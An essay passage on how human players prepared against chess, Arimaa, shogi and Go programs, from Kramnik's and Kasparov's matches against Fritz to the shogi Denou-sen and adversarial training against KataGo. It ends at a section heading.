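Suppose a player discovers that the program likes to capture a certain pawn on the edge of the board with its queen, after which he can shut the queen out of play. He offers the pawn in 20 practice games, and the program takes it in 18 of them. The observed success rate is 90%, but 20 games leave a lot of uncertainty about the true rate. A standard way to express it is the Wilson interval. With observed rate p, number of games n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

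[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 20, the Wilson interval is (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103%, although a bait's success rate cannot exceed 100%. With 90 successes in 100 games, the Wilson interval would narrow to about 83% to 94%.

The calculation assumes that the games are independent. If the program is deterministic and the player makes the same moves every time, all 20 games will be identical and count as only one. He has to vary the moves leading to the position, or the settings, within the range that might occur in the match.

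A player who tests many baits and picks the one with the best score is likely to overestimate how well it works. Suppose he tries 30 baits in 20 games each, and each bait really works 70% of the time. Any one bait has only about a 3.5% chance of working in 18 or more of its games, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is about two in three. He can correct for this by playing 20 new games with the chosen bait and counting only those.

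Next he tests how well the bait still works when conditions change. The results in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Condition changed | Program takes the pawn | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Hash table twice as large | 17 of 20 | 64–95% |
| Same position, different move order | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Four times as much thinking time | 6 of 20 | 15–52% |

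The first three results are too close to tell apart, so they give the player no reason to worry about the hash table or the move order, although 20 games could easily miss a moderate effect. Thinking time clearly matters. With four times as much, the program probably searches far enough ahead to find that the queen can't get back.

If the match machine is four times as fast as the player's computer, he can therefore expect the bait to fail more often than it works. A gap of that size is realistic. Doggers reports in *Kramnik-Deep Fritz starts today* that in 2006 Fritz examined 1.5 million positions a second on a standard notebook and about eight million on the match machine.

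The opening book determines whether the player gets to offer the pawn. If the developers change the book's weights so that the program enters the required opening in only half its games, a bait that works 90% of the time succeeds in 45% of games, or 35% at the lower end of the interval. Even after the program takes the bait, the player still has to beat it, and it may defend very well without its queen. Before using the bait, he should also check how good his position is if the program leaves the pawn alone.

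### Closed positions

In a closed position, the two sides' pawns block each other and leave few open lines for the pieces. There is little to calculate, and any useful plan takes many moves to prepare. A person can decide where to break through and work backwards from there. If a program searches a limited number of plies, all its sensible moves may score about the same, and then it shuffles its pieces back and forth.

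Kasparov's third game against X3D Fritz, in New York in November 2003, is the best-known case. He was a point behind in a four-game match. On move five Fritz, playing Black, advanced a queenside pawn one square (5...a6), which let Kasparov close that side of the board at once with 6.c5. David Levy, an international master who had played matches against computers since 1978, wrote for ChessBase that he was already convinced the program would lose. Two moves later Fritz advanced the same pawn again. The grandmaster Karsten Mueller (2003) thought this might have been the losing move, because the pawn became weak and the position stayed closed.

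Kasparov captured the pawn on move 16. Mueller was surprised that Fritz didn't evaluate its own position as much worse, as any human player would have. Black's only real plan was to advance the f-pawn and attack on the other side of the board, but Fritz never moved that pawn. Kasparov walked his king across to safety behind his own pawns, doubled his pressure on the queen's side, and avoided anything tactical. Fritz's team resigned on move 45. According to ChessBase, the program's evaluation still had White only about a pawn and a half ahead.

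It is unclear how much of this was a general weakness of chess programs. Mueller wondered whether the programmers had forbidden Fritz to move the f-pawn because that would expose its king. Levy thought that some other programs might have found the plan, but it didn't suit Fritz's style. The bad opening may have come from Fritz's opening book rather than its own calculation. Harding (2003), in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, understood that Fritz would probably not have played 7...a5 if it had been calculating. In that case, the developers could have avoided a repeat by deleting a few lines from the book, without teaching the program anything about closed positions.

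Other players had used the method before. In 2000 the Dutch grandmaster Loek van Wely beat a version of Fritz in 25 moves by locking the centre and slowly preparing an attack on the king. Harding calls this classic computer-killing but adds that only a very strong player can do it, and only occasionally. Later that year van Wely played four games against Fritz 6, at 25 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. He lost both games with Black and drew both with White. A long plan is hard to carry out when the player must also check every move for tactics in little time.

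### Exchanging queens early

The queen takes part in most of the sudden tactics that programs excel at. Once both queens are off the board, more depends on pawn structure and on where the kings and rooks will stand 20 moves later. Programs in 2002 evaluated these less reliably.

In Bahrain, Kramnik had exchanged queens by the ninth move in each of the first three games. He drew the first and won the next two. In game 2, Fritz moved a developed bishop back to its starting square with 12...Bf8. ChessBase's *Kramnik Squeezes the Machine to Win Game 2* (2002) says that even the lowliest human player would never consider this move, but it followed from Fritz's search. In that search, Kramnik's best reply was a knight retreat, after which Fritz could repeat its own move and head for a draw. Kramnik did not want a draw and started to advance on the queenside.

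He still came close to losing his advantage. Exchanging queens had made tactics rarer, but Fritz played the bishop check 27...Bc4+, which started a series of tactics he had never imagined. For a time he almost resigned himself to a draw, but he kept his advantage into a rook endgame, in which Fritz defended passively, and won on move 57.

Accounts differ on whether this was anti-computer play. Kramnik told Greengard that he had tried an anti-computer strategy in his training games and found that it no longer worked. Fritz pushed its pawns, built a centre and began activity on the flank. He was shocked by how much its positional play had improved, so he decided to play "normal chess". ChessBase's final report on the match, however, praises his "early demonstrations of anti-computer chess", and Friedel describes it similarly in his later ChessBase account.

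The two sides seem to mean different things by anti-computer play. The strategy that failed in training relied on a program playing aimlessly when left alone. In the match, Kramnik chose among sound openings, including the Berlin Defence, which he had used against Kasparov in their 2000 title match. But he also said he had realised that a person could outplay the program in "very strategic endgames". Steering towards them is a mild form of anti-computer play, and it is safer than the strategy that failed in training because the moves are good even if the program plays those endgames well.

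### Plans longer than the search

Some positions are drawn or lost, but the result is too many moves away for the program to find by searching. Kramnik's first game in Bahrain reached such a position. Mueller (2002) notes that after 10...Ke8, White could break down Black's position only with very long-term plans. Fritz didn't find one, and its pawn advance on move 25 made the draw evident. Mueller doubted that a human would have made that move.

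The fifty-move rule gives the human another way to exploit a limited search. A player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. That is 100 plies, so an ordinary search doesn't reach the draw until the limit is near. Until then, a program that is ahead on material but can't break through keeps moving its pieces around with a favourable score. Once the search reaches the draw, more waiting scores zero. A pawn move or a sacrifice resets the count and may still score above zero, so the program plays it even if it is bad.

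In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) describes a game he played in 2004 against Fritz 7 at reduced strength. He had blundered badly and twice lost a rook for a minor piece, but by move 45 the pawns had blocked the board completely. Fritz did not push a pawn until move 94 or another until move 142, and it conceded a draw on move 192. The newer Fritz 9, at full strength, still put White 2.6 pawns ahead after 15 minutes of analysis. Mackenzie thought a programmer could write code to detect a total blockade, but expected trouble with positions that were almost blocked.

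Unlike Mackenzie, who had stumbled into his blockade, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura built blockades on purpose. In 2008 he beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in an online game with three minutes for each side and no extra time per move. Copeland explains how in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Nakamura let Rybka take space until the pawns had locked together, then gave up both his rooks for minor pieces. Rooks are worth little when no lines are open, but the exchanges raised Rybka's evaluation of its position, so it rated a draw as a bad result. As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka avoided the draw by opening the position with a pawn advance, which was a serious error. Nakamura broke through and gave checkmate on move 271.

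He had to average less than 0.7 seconds a move. Harding had written in 2003 that computers already dominated blitz, and in open positions they did. But once a blockade is complete, the human needs almost no calculation and can play very fast without much risk. The short time limit also hurt Rybka, which according to Copeland was in severe time trouble when it missed a chance to build its own fortress. The game is therefore good evidence that the method could draw, but weaker evidence that it could win at normal speeds.

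Copeland watched such games live and recalls that masters at first managed only draws, by closing the position, and later found ways to win by trial and error. The program kept repeating the strategic mistakes it had made in earlier games. The masters were studying a fixed opponent in public, without a practice copy.

A program can also lose points to another program through the same behaviour. *What a way to win*, a report on a game between the programs Rybka and Zappa, describes how Zappa's operator turned down a draw although Zappa had a fortress and no winning chances. According to the report, he knew that Rybka, which had extra material, would soon sacrifice a pawn to avoid a draw under the fifty-move rule.

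### Leaving the opening book

An unusual early move takes a program out of its opening book and makes it calculate in a phase where plans matter more than tactics, but the human also gives up his own opening knowledge. Kasparov avoided his regular openings against Deep Blue in 1997, a strategy Harding calls fatal. In the first game he began 1.Nf3, 2.g3 and 3.b3, got the better position after the machine made mistakes on moves 11 and 12, and won. In the sixth he played a variation already known to lose and resigned after 19 moves.

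Kasparov did better in January 2003 against Deep Junior, another commercial program. In the first game he followed a sharp known line and on move 13 played an improvement on earlier games. The program had no prepared reply to this difficult position, which Kasparov knew better than an opponent could on first sight. It immediately made a mistake and lost in 27 moves. By the third game, though, Junior's team had switched to a different sixth move. The match ended level, with one win each and four draws.

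Harding thinks the weak point is the program's opening book for Black. After a second-best opening move, White usually loses only the initial advantage, while Black may end up clearly worse. The program's team may also include a fashionable move in the book that someone later refutes, or a sound one that leads to positions the program plays badly. With a practice copy, the player can look for such lines by letting the program follow its book to the end and then checking its first calculated evaluation. If that evaluation is already poor for the program, or much too high for the position, he should follow the book line to its end.

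### Why preparation did not win the matches

Kramnik led 3–1 at the halfway point in Bahrain, but he didn't win another game, and the match ended 4–4. During the two rest days, the Fritz team went over the weaknesses he had exposed and changed the program's openings, which the rules allowed within limits. In the next two games the queens stayed on the board much longer. Kramnik told Greengard that he had serious problems in the second half because he wasn't getting the openings he wanted. He estimated Fritz's average strength at about 2800 or slightly more, but thought it played at 3000 in some positions, where a human could at best suffer and draw.

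The team had made strategic endgames less likely to occur, but the engine still played them as badly as before. A player who prepares for one type of position therefore needs several ways to reach it, preferably including some he doesn't show in the first game.

Kramnik also made mistakes that knowing more about Fritz could not have prevented. In game 5 he was defending a difficult but drawable position and had 15 minutes for six moves. According to ChessBase's *SHOCKER! Iceman Kramnik loses game 5* (2002), he had rejected a queen move, then forgot why it lost and played it. Fritz won a piece with a knight check, and Kramnik resigned.

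In game 6 Kramnik sacrificed a knight for an attack. He told Greengard he did so partly because he was in the lead and wanted some fun. Fritz found the defence, and Kramnik resigned in a position that later analysis suggested he could have drawn. He disagreed and thought the position was objectively lost, though a computer might not find the win because it didn't recognise the fortress.

Kasparov made a similar mistake in 2003 and lost the second game of his match against X3D Fritz. He had a good position but was short of time, and on move 32 he moved the wrong rook. He was using a virtual-reality display and had to call out his moves, which Levy thought contributed to the blunder. At a real board, a player lifts the piece and sees the position without it before choosing a square. When Kasparov's assistant later asked him to imagine the position without the rook, he saw the problem immediately.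 Practice against the copy should therefore use the same board, display and way of entering moves as the match. The match ended 2–2, although Levy scored the openings 3½ to ½ in Kasparov's favour.

Vladimir Kramnik had the final match version of Deep Fritz for weeks before their 2006 match in Bonn and could see its opening book during play, but he lost 2–4 (FIDE, *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz*, 2006). In the second game he outplayed the program with Black and took it "to the edge of defeat" (ChessBase, *Man vs machine shocker*, 2006). The program defended until the game was clearly drawn, and then Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move.

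The human lost a game to a one-move blunder in each of the three matches against Fritz. If those games had been drawn and the others had gone the same way, Kramnik would have won in Bahrain by 4½–3½ and Kasparov in New York by 2½–1½. Kramnik would still have lost in Bonn, by 2½–3½. The other games would have gone differently, since players take different risks when the score changes. Still, the comparison suggests that by 2006, bad luck and tiredness no longer explained the whole result. Kramnik knew this Fritz better than most people have ever known a chess opponent, but the "few tiny weaknesses" he had found beforehand were not enough to avoid defeat.

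### Sharp's win at Arimaa

On each turn in Arimaa, a player makes up to four steps with his pieces. Stronger pieces can push or pull weaker ones, including onto trap squares, where undefended pieces are removed. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit, the weakest piece, to the far side. An average position has about 17,000 legal moves. The pieces move slowly, which helps people plan ahead. Humans won the Arimaa Challenge every year from 2004 to 2014.

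Arimaa players also had an anti-computer method that *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (Wu, 2015) calls a swindle. Most strong programs, including older versions of Wu's program Sharp, evaluated a position by adding separate terms for material, trap control and so on. A person in a hopeless position could give away a lot of material to start a rabbit attack in one corner. The program took the material because doing so raised its total, but its extra pieces were then too far away to stop the rabbit.

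Wu changed the evaluation so that the program estimated short-term danger separately. If g and s are the chances that Gold and Silver win soon through a rabbit attack, and p is Gold's chance in a longer game, then Gold's total chance is

g + p(1 − g − s).

Suppose Sharp is playing Silver, no attack is under way, and Gold has a 5% total chance of winning. A capture would reduce p, Gold's chance of winning without a successful attack, to 2%, but allow an attack with a 25% chance of success. Gold's total chance would become 0.25 + 0.02 × 0.75, or about 27%, so Sharp should leave the piece alone. An evaluation that only added up material would have favoured the capture. The change gained about 15 Elo points in games between versions of Sharp. It probably helped more against people who deliberately looked for swindles, because the older versions were not designed to look for them.

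Much larger improvements came from better search and new rules about where to place pieces. Wu estimates that Sharp gained about 200 Elo points in self-play before the 2014 competition and another 400 before the 2015 one. He equates a 400-point advantage with odds of about 10 to 1. Anyone who prepared for the 2015 competition by studying the 2014 version was therefore studying a much weaker program.

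In the 2015 screening games, which were open to human players, Sharp won 28 and lost 2. It then had to win a best-of-three contest against each of three chosen defenders, and won 7–2 overall. Slashdot's *Computer Beats Humans At Arimaa* (2015) reported that Sharp had decided the Challenge by sweeping the first two rounds, so both its losses came in the third.

The 30 screening games gave the defenders far less to study than Kramnik's practice copy gave him. Their defeat is good evidence that watching a strong program's recent games may not be enough, but it doesn't show how they would have done with a practice copy. Wu thought Sharp had probably needed some luck to win and was not yet clearly dominant over the best human players. He named the evaluation of opening positions as a particular weakness, so a team with a copy could sensibly have started there.

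### Chess today and games at material odds

In 2026 no human, however well prepared, can expect to beat Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero in a game that starts with equal material. Programs still misjudge some fortresses, but a player has to survive long enough to build one, and a fortress by itself only secures a draw. Humans have a better chance when the program starts with less material.

Such handicap matches go back well before Leela. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes an eight-game match in which the grandmaster Vadim Milov first played two level games with White, losing one and drawing one. Rybka then played two games as Black without its f-pawn, and Milov drew the first and won the second. With the handicap, an old anti-computer method worked again in the game he won. The position closed early, and he slowly built up an attack where he had the extra pawn, while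 Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay.

Today Leela plays people after giving up a knight, a rook or even its queen. These games suit study by hand well, because the missing piece is known in advance and every game starts from the same position. A player can test which exchanges Leela avoids, find openings in which it has to allow them, and check whether the simplified position is still easy to win at the match time limit. The practice copy needs the same network and settings as the match opponent, since a network trained for odds games may choose quite different moves from ordinary Leela.

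We can't tell from a player's score against Leela in a series of online blitz games whether he studied a practice copy beforehand. Some people may try an opening, lose, and try another, as Crafty's opponents did in the 1990s. Measuring how much preparation helps would require comparing players of similar strength with and without a practice copy, against the same version and at the same odds.

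## Prepared play against shogi programs, 2007–2017

Professional players of shogi, the Japanese form of chess, have long prepared for particular programs. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (6)* (Takizawa, 2020) lists the 21 main games they played against programs from 2007 to 2017. The professionals won six, lost fourteen and drew one. Their access to the programs improved greatly, from old game records in 2007 to months with the frozen match version in 2016. The programs also became much stronger, so better access didn't lead to steadily better results.

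### Drops, promotion and counting pieces

In shogi, each player starts with 20 pieces on a nine-by-nine board. A player who captures a piece can later place it on almost any empty square as their own instead of moving, which is called a drop. Exchanges therefore don't simplify the game as they do in chess. Kramnik could exchange queens early against Fritz and play a quieter position, but a shogi player who exchanges bishops has to consider his opponent dropping a bishop in his camp on the next move. Because pieces never leave the game for good, programs also have no endgame tables to rely on.

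A piece may promote when it enters, leaves or moves within the three ranks farthest from its owner. A promoted bishop keeps its diagonal moves and can also move one square forward, backward or sideways. Promotion is optional for a bishop, but players almost always promote because the promoted piece can do everything the ordinary one can. The exceptions mostly involve a rule against giving checkmate with a dropped pawn.

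If both kings reach the far side of the board, checkmate becomes very unlikely and the players count pieces instead. Rooks and bishops are worth five points each, and every other piece except the king is worth one. In professional play, the game is a draw if both sides have at least 24 points.

### Watanabe and the older Bonanza

On 21 March 2007, Akira Watanabe played Bonanza, the reigning computer shogi champion, with two hours for each side. Watanabe held the Ryuo title, one of the two most important in shogi. He had prepared by studying Bonanza's old games, but the program had improved since then and ran on a faster computer.

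Watanabe's preparation was still useful for the opening. The new version of Bonanza moved its rook to the fourth file and its king into the corner, as he had expected from the old version's games. But those games had also led him to expect a weaker opponent. During the game, some of Bonanza's moves looked inferior to him, and he analysed them at length in case he had missed something. A practice copy would have let him check such moves at home.

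Watanabe won after 112 moves. According to *Computer Shogi Comes Out Ahead of Active Professionals* (2013), people had expected Bonanza to struggle, but the game was close until the program overlooked a danger near the end. Watanabe said afterwards that he might have lost if Bonanza had first strengthened its defence. The close game does not show that Bonanza was as strong as a title holder, because two months later it lost to the program YSS at the computer championship, and YSS then lost a 15-minute game to an amateur.

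The women's champion Ichiyo Shimizu was the next professional to face a program in an official challenge. She said she tried to play as if against a human. She lost in October 2010 to Akara, which combined four programs on 169 computers. Matsubara (2015), in *Declaration of the End of the Computer Shogi Project*, explains that the four programs voted on each move, and that in a tie Akara played the choice of the program Gekisashi. To exploit Akara reliably, an opponent would have needed a weakness that several of the programs shared, or a weakness in Gekisashi that appeared when the others disagreed.

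### Yonenaga's second move

Kunio Yonenaga prepared specifically to play Bonkras, the program that had won the 2011 computer championship. He was president of the Japan Shogi Association and a former champion, but he was 68 and had retired in 2003. They played on 14 January 2012 in the first Denou-sen, a series of matches between professionals and programs. Bonkras's developer had given him a computer with the program installed, and he had played many practice games on it.

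Yonenaga already knew from the draw that he would move second. Bonanza's author also told him that programs related to Bonanza behaved strangely if the second player began with something like king to 6b, one square diagonally forward. This was useful because Bonanza's source code had been public since 2009 and other developers were building on it, so their programs could share its weaknesses. Takizawa counts five entrants that used the code in the 2011 championship and ten in 2013.

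Yonenaga tried the king move in a public practice game in December 2011, with 15 minutes each and then a minute per move, and lost in 85 moves. He played it again in the match, with three hours each. Takizawa writes that Yonenaga appeared to be holding Bonkras back, but the program later broke through, promoted a pawn and had a forced checkmate. Yonenaga lost after 113 moves.

The king move took Bonkras out of its opening book, but the program could still search and evaluate the positions that followed. To win, Yonenaga needed it to keep misjudging those positions long enough to give him a decisive advantage. The match hardware made this harder because Bonkras, running on six servers, examined about 18 million positions a second and could search much further than a copy on a single ordinary computer.

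Kosaku's *How the Evolution of Shogi AI Influenced Opening Choices in Official Games* describes how the program Ponanza began games in 2015 by moving its king one square forward. The move gave up the benefit of playing first in order to draw the opponent into an opening that several strong programs rated as slightly worse. Ponanza won all seven games in that year's championship final.

Yonenaga's defeat is weak evidence of how an active professional would have done with the same preparation. People also disagreed at the time about how strong the programs were. Bonkras's developer had compared the best ones to lower- or middle-ranking professionals, while Asiajin's *The First Top-Pro-vs-Computer Shogi(Japanese Chess) Match Was Won By Computer* (2012) reported that people had until then rated them at top amateur level.

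### Five against five in 2013

Immediately after the game, Yonenaga announced a second Denou-sen with five professionals against five programs. The format lasted three years, and two-game matches against a single program followed.

| Year | Hours each | Professionals' wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2014 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2015 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2016 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
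| 2017 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In 2013 the programs had no common hardware limit. Tsutsukana ran on one processor, while GPS Shogi used nearly 700 computers, most of them iMacs, and examined about 280 million positions a second. Hiroyuki Miura, who played GPS Shogi, could not have tested the match version at home even with a copy of the software.

Miura chose openings he trusted rather than anti-computer play, and lost in 102 moves. The Japan Times reported that he had an early advantage but gradually lost momentum, and that he apologised for failing in his duty to win. He also said he would have prepared with more urgency had he known how strong the program was. Watanabe had made the same mistake, but against a program too weak to take advantage of it.

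The one draw came from a weakness in Puella α, the successor to Bonkras. Yasuaki Tsukada was in trouble, but the game turned into a count of pieces. *Editor's Afterword* (ST, 2013), a column in a Japanese physics journal, reports that the program couldn't judge this kind of contest, and that Tsukada captured one piece after another until he had enough for a draw. Such positions are rare, and an opponent can exploit the weakness only after getting their king safely across the board.

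### Practice copies in 2014

For the 2014 match, the organisers limited each program to a single six-core processor and allowed no changes after a preliminary tournament in early November 2013. The professionals then trained against the programs they would face. Ponanza had searched about 30 million positions a second on ten processors in 2013, but now searched about three million on hardware a professional could have at home.

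The professionals nevertheless lost 4–1. Masayuki Toyoshima was the only one to win, beating YSS on 29 March 2014, almost five months after the preliminary tournament. He won in 83 moves and used 2 hours and 8 minutes of his five hours, while the other four used between 4 hours 39 minutes and the full five. His fast play fits the idea that he had already met similar positions in practice, but a player who is winning a short game also has less to think about. The other four had also been able to practise, so having a copy of the program was not enough by itself.

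Kohei Funae lost to Tsutsukana in 184 moves on 6 April 2013, then beat the same version on 31 December. The program ran on a single processor both times. Funae's better result must therefore have come from his own play, chance variation in the program's moves, or some difference in match conditions. He had nine months to learn from the April game, but one win is weak evidence that he had learned to beat the program, since a player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win the second a third of the time without learning anything.

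Tatsuya Sugai lost to the program Shueso in the first game of the 2014 match and played it again in July, with eight hours for each side. He had more time and had already played the program once, but he lost again, resigning after move 144. The rematch lasted almost 20 hours, including breaks.

The 2014 match also produced a dispute over a late correction to the program YaneuraOu, though the details are unconfirmed. The usual account is that the developer supplied a corrected version after the deadline and the organisers accepted it, but then went back to the original because the new version was noticeably stronger. If so, a repair meant to stop the program from malfunctioning also made the professional's practice less useful, and the organisers had to choose between a program with a bug and one the professional hadn't studied.

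### Nagase's bishop and Akutsu's bait

The professionals won the 2015 match 3–2. Shintaro Saito beat Apery, Takuya Nagase beat Selene and Chikara Akutsu beat AWAKE, while YaneuraOu and Ponanza won their games. The professionals had lost 4–1 the year before, but five games a year are too few to establish that they had learned to prepare better. They won four of the ten games over the two years. If those wins were distributed among the games at random, the yearly totals would differ by at least two wins slightly more than half the time.

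In his game against Selene on 21 March, Nagase moved his bishop into the promotion zone and left it unpromoted. *Does Prior Information Affect Players' Behaviour in Strategic Situations?* (Yano, 2017), a student thesis, reports that this move triggered a bug in the program and gave Nagase the win.

A programmer could introduce such a bug while trying to save search time. Refusing to promote a bishop is almost never useful, so the search can usually leave that option out. But if the program also leaves it out when processing the opponent's moves, it can't represent a legal move that the opponent has just made. Its internal board then no longer matches the real one, and its next move may be illegal. More search wouldn't help, because the program would be searching from the wrong position.

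After the game Nagase said he had wanted to skip the middlegame, where programs are at their best, and that the opening had left standard theory. The plan was risky because programs are also far better than people at finding forced checkmates. It makes sense for a player who expects to enter the final phase with an advantage, or who is holding back another way to win. Yano calls the bishop move decisive, but the result doesn't show whether Nagase would also have won by promoting the bishop as usual.

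Akutsu's game against AWAKE, on 11 April, decided the match. By the usual account, Akutsu left a gap that invited AWAKE to drop a bishop on 2h, deep in his camp, where he could trap it. An amateur had reportedly exposed the same weakness in a public challenge with a cash prize. When AWAKE dropped the bishop, its developer, Ryoichi Kyose, reportedly resigned on its behalf after only 21 moves. Takizawa's table confirms Akutsu's win but doesn't give the moves or the game's length, so these details remain unconfirmed.

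If the account is accurate, AWAKE had a blind spot rather than a bug like Selene's. Dropping a bishop in the enemy camp looks attractive because the bishop threatens to promote, but the program may not search far enough ahead to see it captured. Akutsu would have needed to reach the right position and leave the right gap for the drop. A player with a practice copy could test how often the program takes such bait, as in the chess example of the pawn on the edge of the board.

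AWAKE was a strong program. In May 2015, a few weeks after losing to Akutsu, it beat Ponanza in the second qualifying round of the computer championship, Ponanza's only loss of the event. AWAKE finished third in the final. Selene also reached the final but lost all seven games. The developers may have changed both programs since the match, so these results don't give the exact strength of the versions the professionals faced.

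### The argument over exploiting a known flaw

Yano thinks professionals should not play this way. He accepts that a player should prepare for a particular opponent, but he considers tricks different. He argues that because a human and a program play under the same rules, the human should play as he would against another person. In his view, Nagase was avoiding a real contest. He suspects that knowing they faced a computer, and the heavy publicity about its strength, intimidated the professionals into distorting their normal play.

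He tested this idea with a simplified poker game. The deck had one ace and three kings, and the ace always won. The first player could bet or fold, and the second could then call the bet or fold. Twenty-four people played against each other, and another 20 played against a computer, for 50 rounds each. Those playing the computer first read a warning that they couldn't outguess it. As second player with a king, people called 71.5% of the time against other people but only 43% against the computer. In game theory's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the second player calls 75% of the time.

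Yano's experiment does show that people played more cautiously against the computer, but only those people received the warning, so the warning may have mattered more than the kind of opponent. Their caution also didn't lower their average earnings, because the computer always bet at the equilibrium rate, and a second player with a king then earns the same on average by calling or folding. Most importantly, these people knew almost nothing about the program's weaknesses. A professional who plays an odd move because he has seen a program mishandle it is using information about his opponent, so fear isn't needed to explain his choice.

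Another objection is that exploiting a flaw may not give the organisers and audience the match they want. People who watch to see whether a professional can outplay a program learn little from a game that ends when the program fails to recognise a legal move, or when its developer resigns after 21 moves. The objection is stronger if the flaw was already public, since the developer of a frozen program may know exactly how it will be exploited but be unable to fix it.

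The main reply is that the developers had agreed to the freeze. The players studied the program because it would stay the same, and the organisers would have had little reason to allow that study if they expected the players to ignore what they found. Yano notes that the professionals told interviewers they were playing to win. The bishop move was also legal. A program that can't process every legal move doesn't fully implement the rules, and its developer can prevent this more easily than the opponent can.

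There was also nothing one-sided about studying the opponent. Kosaku explains that most programs of this period learned from the recorded games of professionals.

A professional might still decide that such a win isn't worth having. Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of his generation, said in a 2014 interview quoted by Yano that winning or losing against a computer meant little. He thought that games between people get their meaning from the players' intentions for the whole game, whereas a program responds only to the current moment. His view is a reason to care less about the result, but it doesn't make a prepared win improper.

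The case for allowing these wins is stronger. Someone who plays to win against a fixed program should be free to use any legal move, including one he knows the program can't handle. If the organisers want to avoid a game like Nagase's, they can allow developers to repair crashes and failures to follow the rules, as the Bonn rules did for "obvious crashes", and let the human test the repaired version. A bait such as the one in AWAKE's game is different, because a repair would take away a weakness that the human had legitimately found.

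### The rules for the 2016 match

The Japan Shogi Association and Dwango, the media company that sponsored the series, set the terms for the next match in *Rules of the 3rd Shogi Denou Tournament* (2015). The winning program had to play a professional in 2016, and its developer had to submit the match version by 23 December 2015. The rules allowed no changes after that date for any reason.

Before the deadline, the developer could make the program more stable and adapt it to professional rules. For example, the piece-counting threshold was 27 points (28 for the first player) in the tournament between programs but 24 in the match, so a program with the wrong setting might misjudge the type of position that saved Tsukada. The developer also had to make the program pause overnight, because each game would last two days.

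The rules also let the developer adjust the program's randomness for play against professionals. This made a memorised game less useful, which Ban had recommended for chess programs. But the organisers banned features intended to make advance study less effective, such as changing the program's style or strength of play under specified conditions. The distinction is not always easy to apply, but it is sensible, because a program that chooses randomly among good moves is still a fixed opponent, while one that detects a practice session can avoid playing its best openings there.

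From late December, the professional could borrow the program to study it. The developer had to report the program's match-day settings, which the organisers passed on to the professional. All programs in the qualifying tournament ran on the same model of computer, with a four-core processor and no overclocking. Dwango kept a copy of the match program.

Despite the freeze, one clause let the developer include a learning function that took in the practice games and made the program stronger, as long as it didn't interfere with practice. The rules didn't specify whether the match copy could use what the practice copy had learned. If it could, the professional would have had a reason to save his best idea for the match.

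### Ponanza's wins in 2016 and 2017

Ponanza won the place in the 2016 match against Takayuki Yamasaki, who had qualified by winning the Eio tournament for professionals. The first game began on 9 April, about fifteen weeks after the submission deadline, so Yamasaki had almost twice as long with the match version as the Bonn rules guaranteed Kramnik. Each side had eight hours of thinking time.

Ponanza won the first game. The second began six weeks later, on 21 May, and since the rules prohibited any change to the program, Yamasaki could study his loss and test new ideas on the same version. Long games, a frozen program and ample practice time gave him most of what a human player could reasonably ask for, but he lost again. He may have found weaknesses that he never got to use.

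In 2017 Ponanza played Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin title, the other of shogi's two most important titles. Ponanza won on 1 April and again on 20 May. Each player had five hours, then one minute for each move. In *Thoughts on Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture he gave the following year, the professional Kazuki Kimura explained that three hours seemed slightly short and six might have tired the human, so the organisers settled on about five. He thought these conditions gave a person enough time to play at full strength. It is less clear how long Sato had to practise against the 2017 program, so his defeat can't be compared directly with Yamasaki's.

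The professionals' success in 2015 did not reverse the general trend. In November of that year, Matsubara announced that the Information Processing Society of Japan was ending its project to build a program that could beat a top professional, because it judged that programs had already caught up. He added that a program would probably come out ahead over many games but might still lose some, which is consistent with professionals winning a few through preparation.

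Kosaku describes Ponanza's two wins over Sato as almost complete victories. Ponanza then stopped competing in the computer championship, and the matches between professionals and programs on equal terms ended. Professionals kept studying programs, but now to find ideas for games against each other. An old formation called gangi appeared in 23 official games in the 2016 season and in 120 the next, mostly after Ponanza used it in the May 2017 championship.

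## Training an adversary against KataGo

A program can look for weaknesses in a practice copy by playing it many thousands of times and learning from the results, whereas a person has to think of a weakness before testing it. Wang and colleagues used this method against the Go program KataGo in 2022 and 2023. They trained an adversary, a program that learns only to beat one frozen program, called the victim, and not to play well in general. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a level far above any human's. Many Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited the weakness.

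### The rules of Go

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and the stones don't move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

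Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores one point for each of its stones on the board and for each empty intersection surrounded only by its stones. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in these experiments.

Before counting, people normally agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner couldn't save them if play continued, and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computer Go, skip this step and count the board as it stands. An empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to nobody, so a player who passes without capturing a few dead enemy stones can lose all the territory around them. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which removes a player's stones only from areas the opponent would keep even by passing on every turn.

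### What the attackers could use

The main victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, which the researchers called Latest. They could query it freely, as anyone with a downloaded copy can, but did not use its weights, the learned numbers inside the network. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

Kramnik had much the same access to Deep Fritz in 2006, but the attackers could also train their adversary against weak early versions of KataGo before moving on to the strong one, because KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training.

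### A search that predicts the victim's replies

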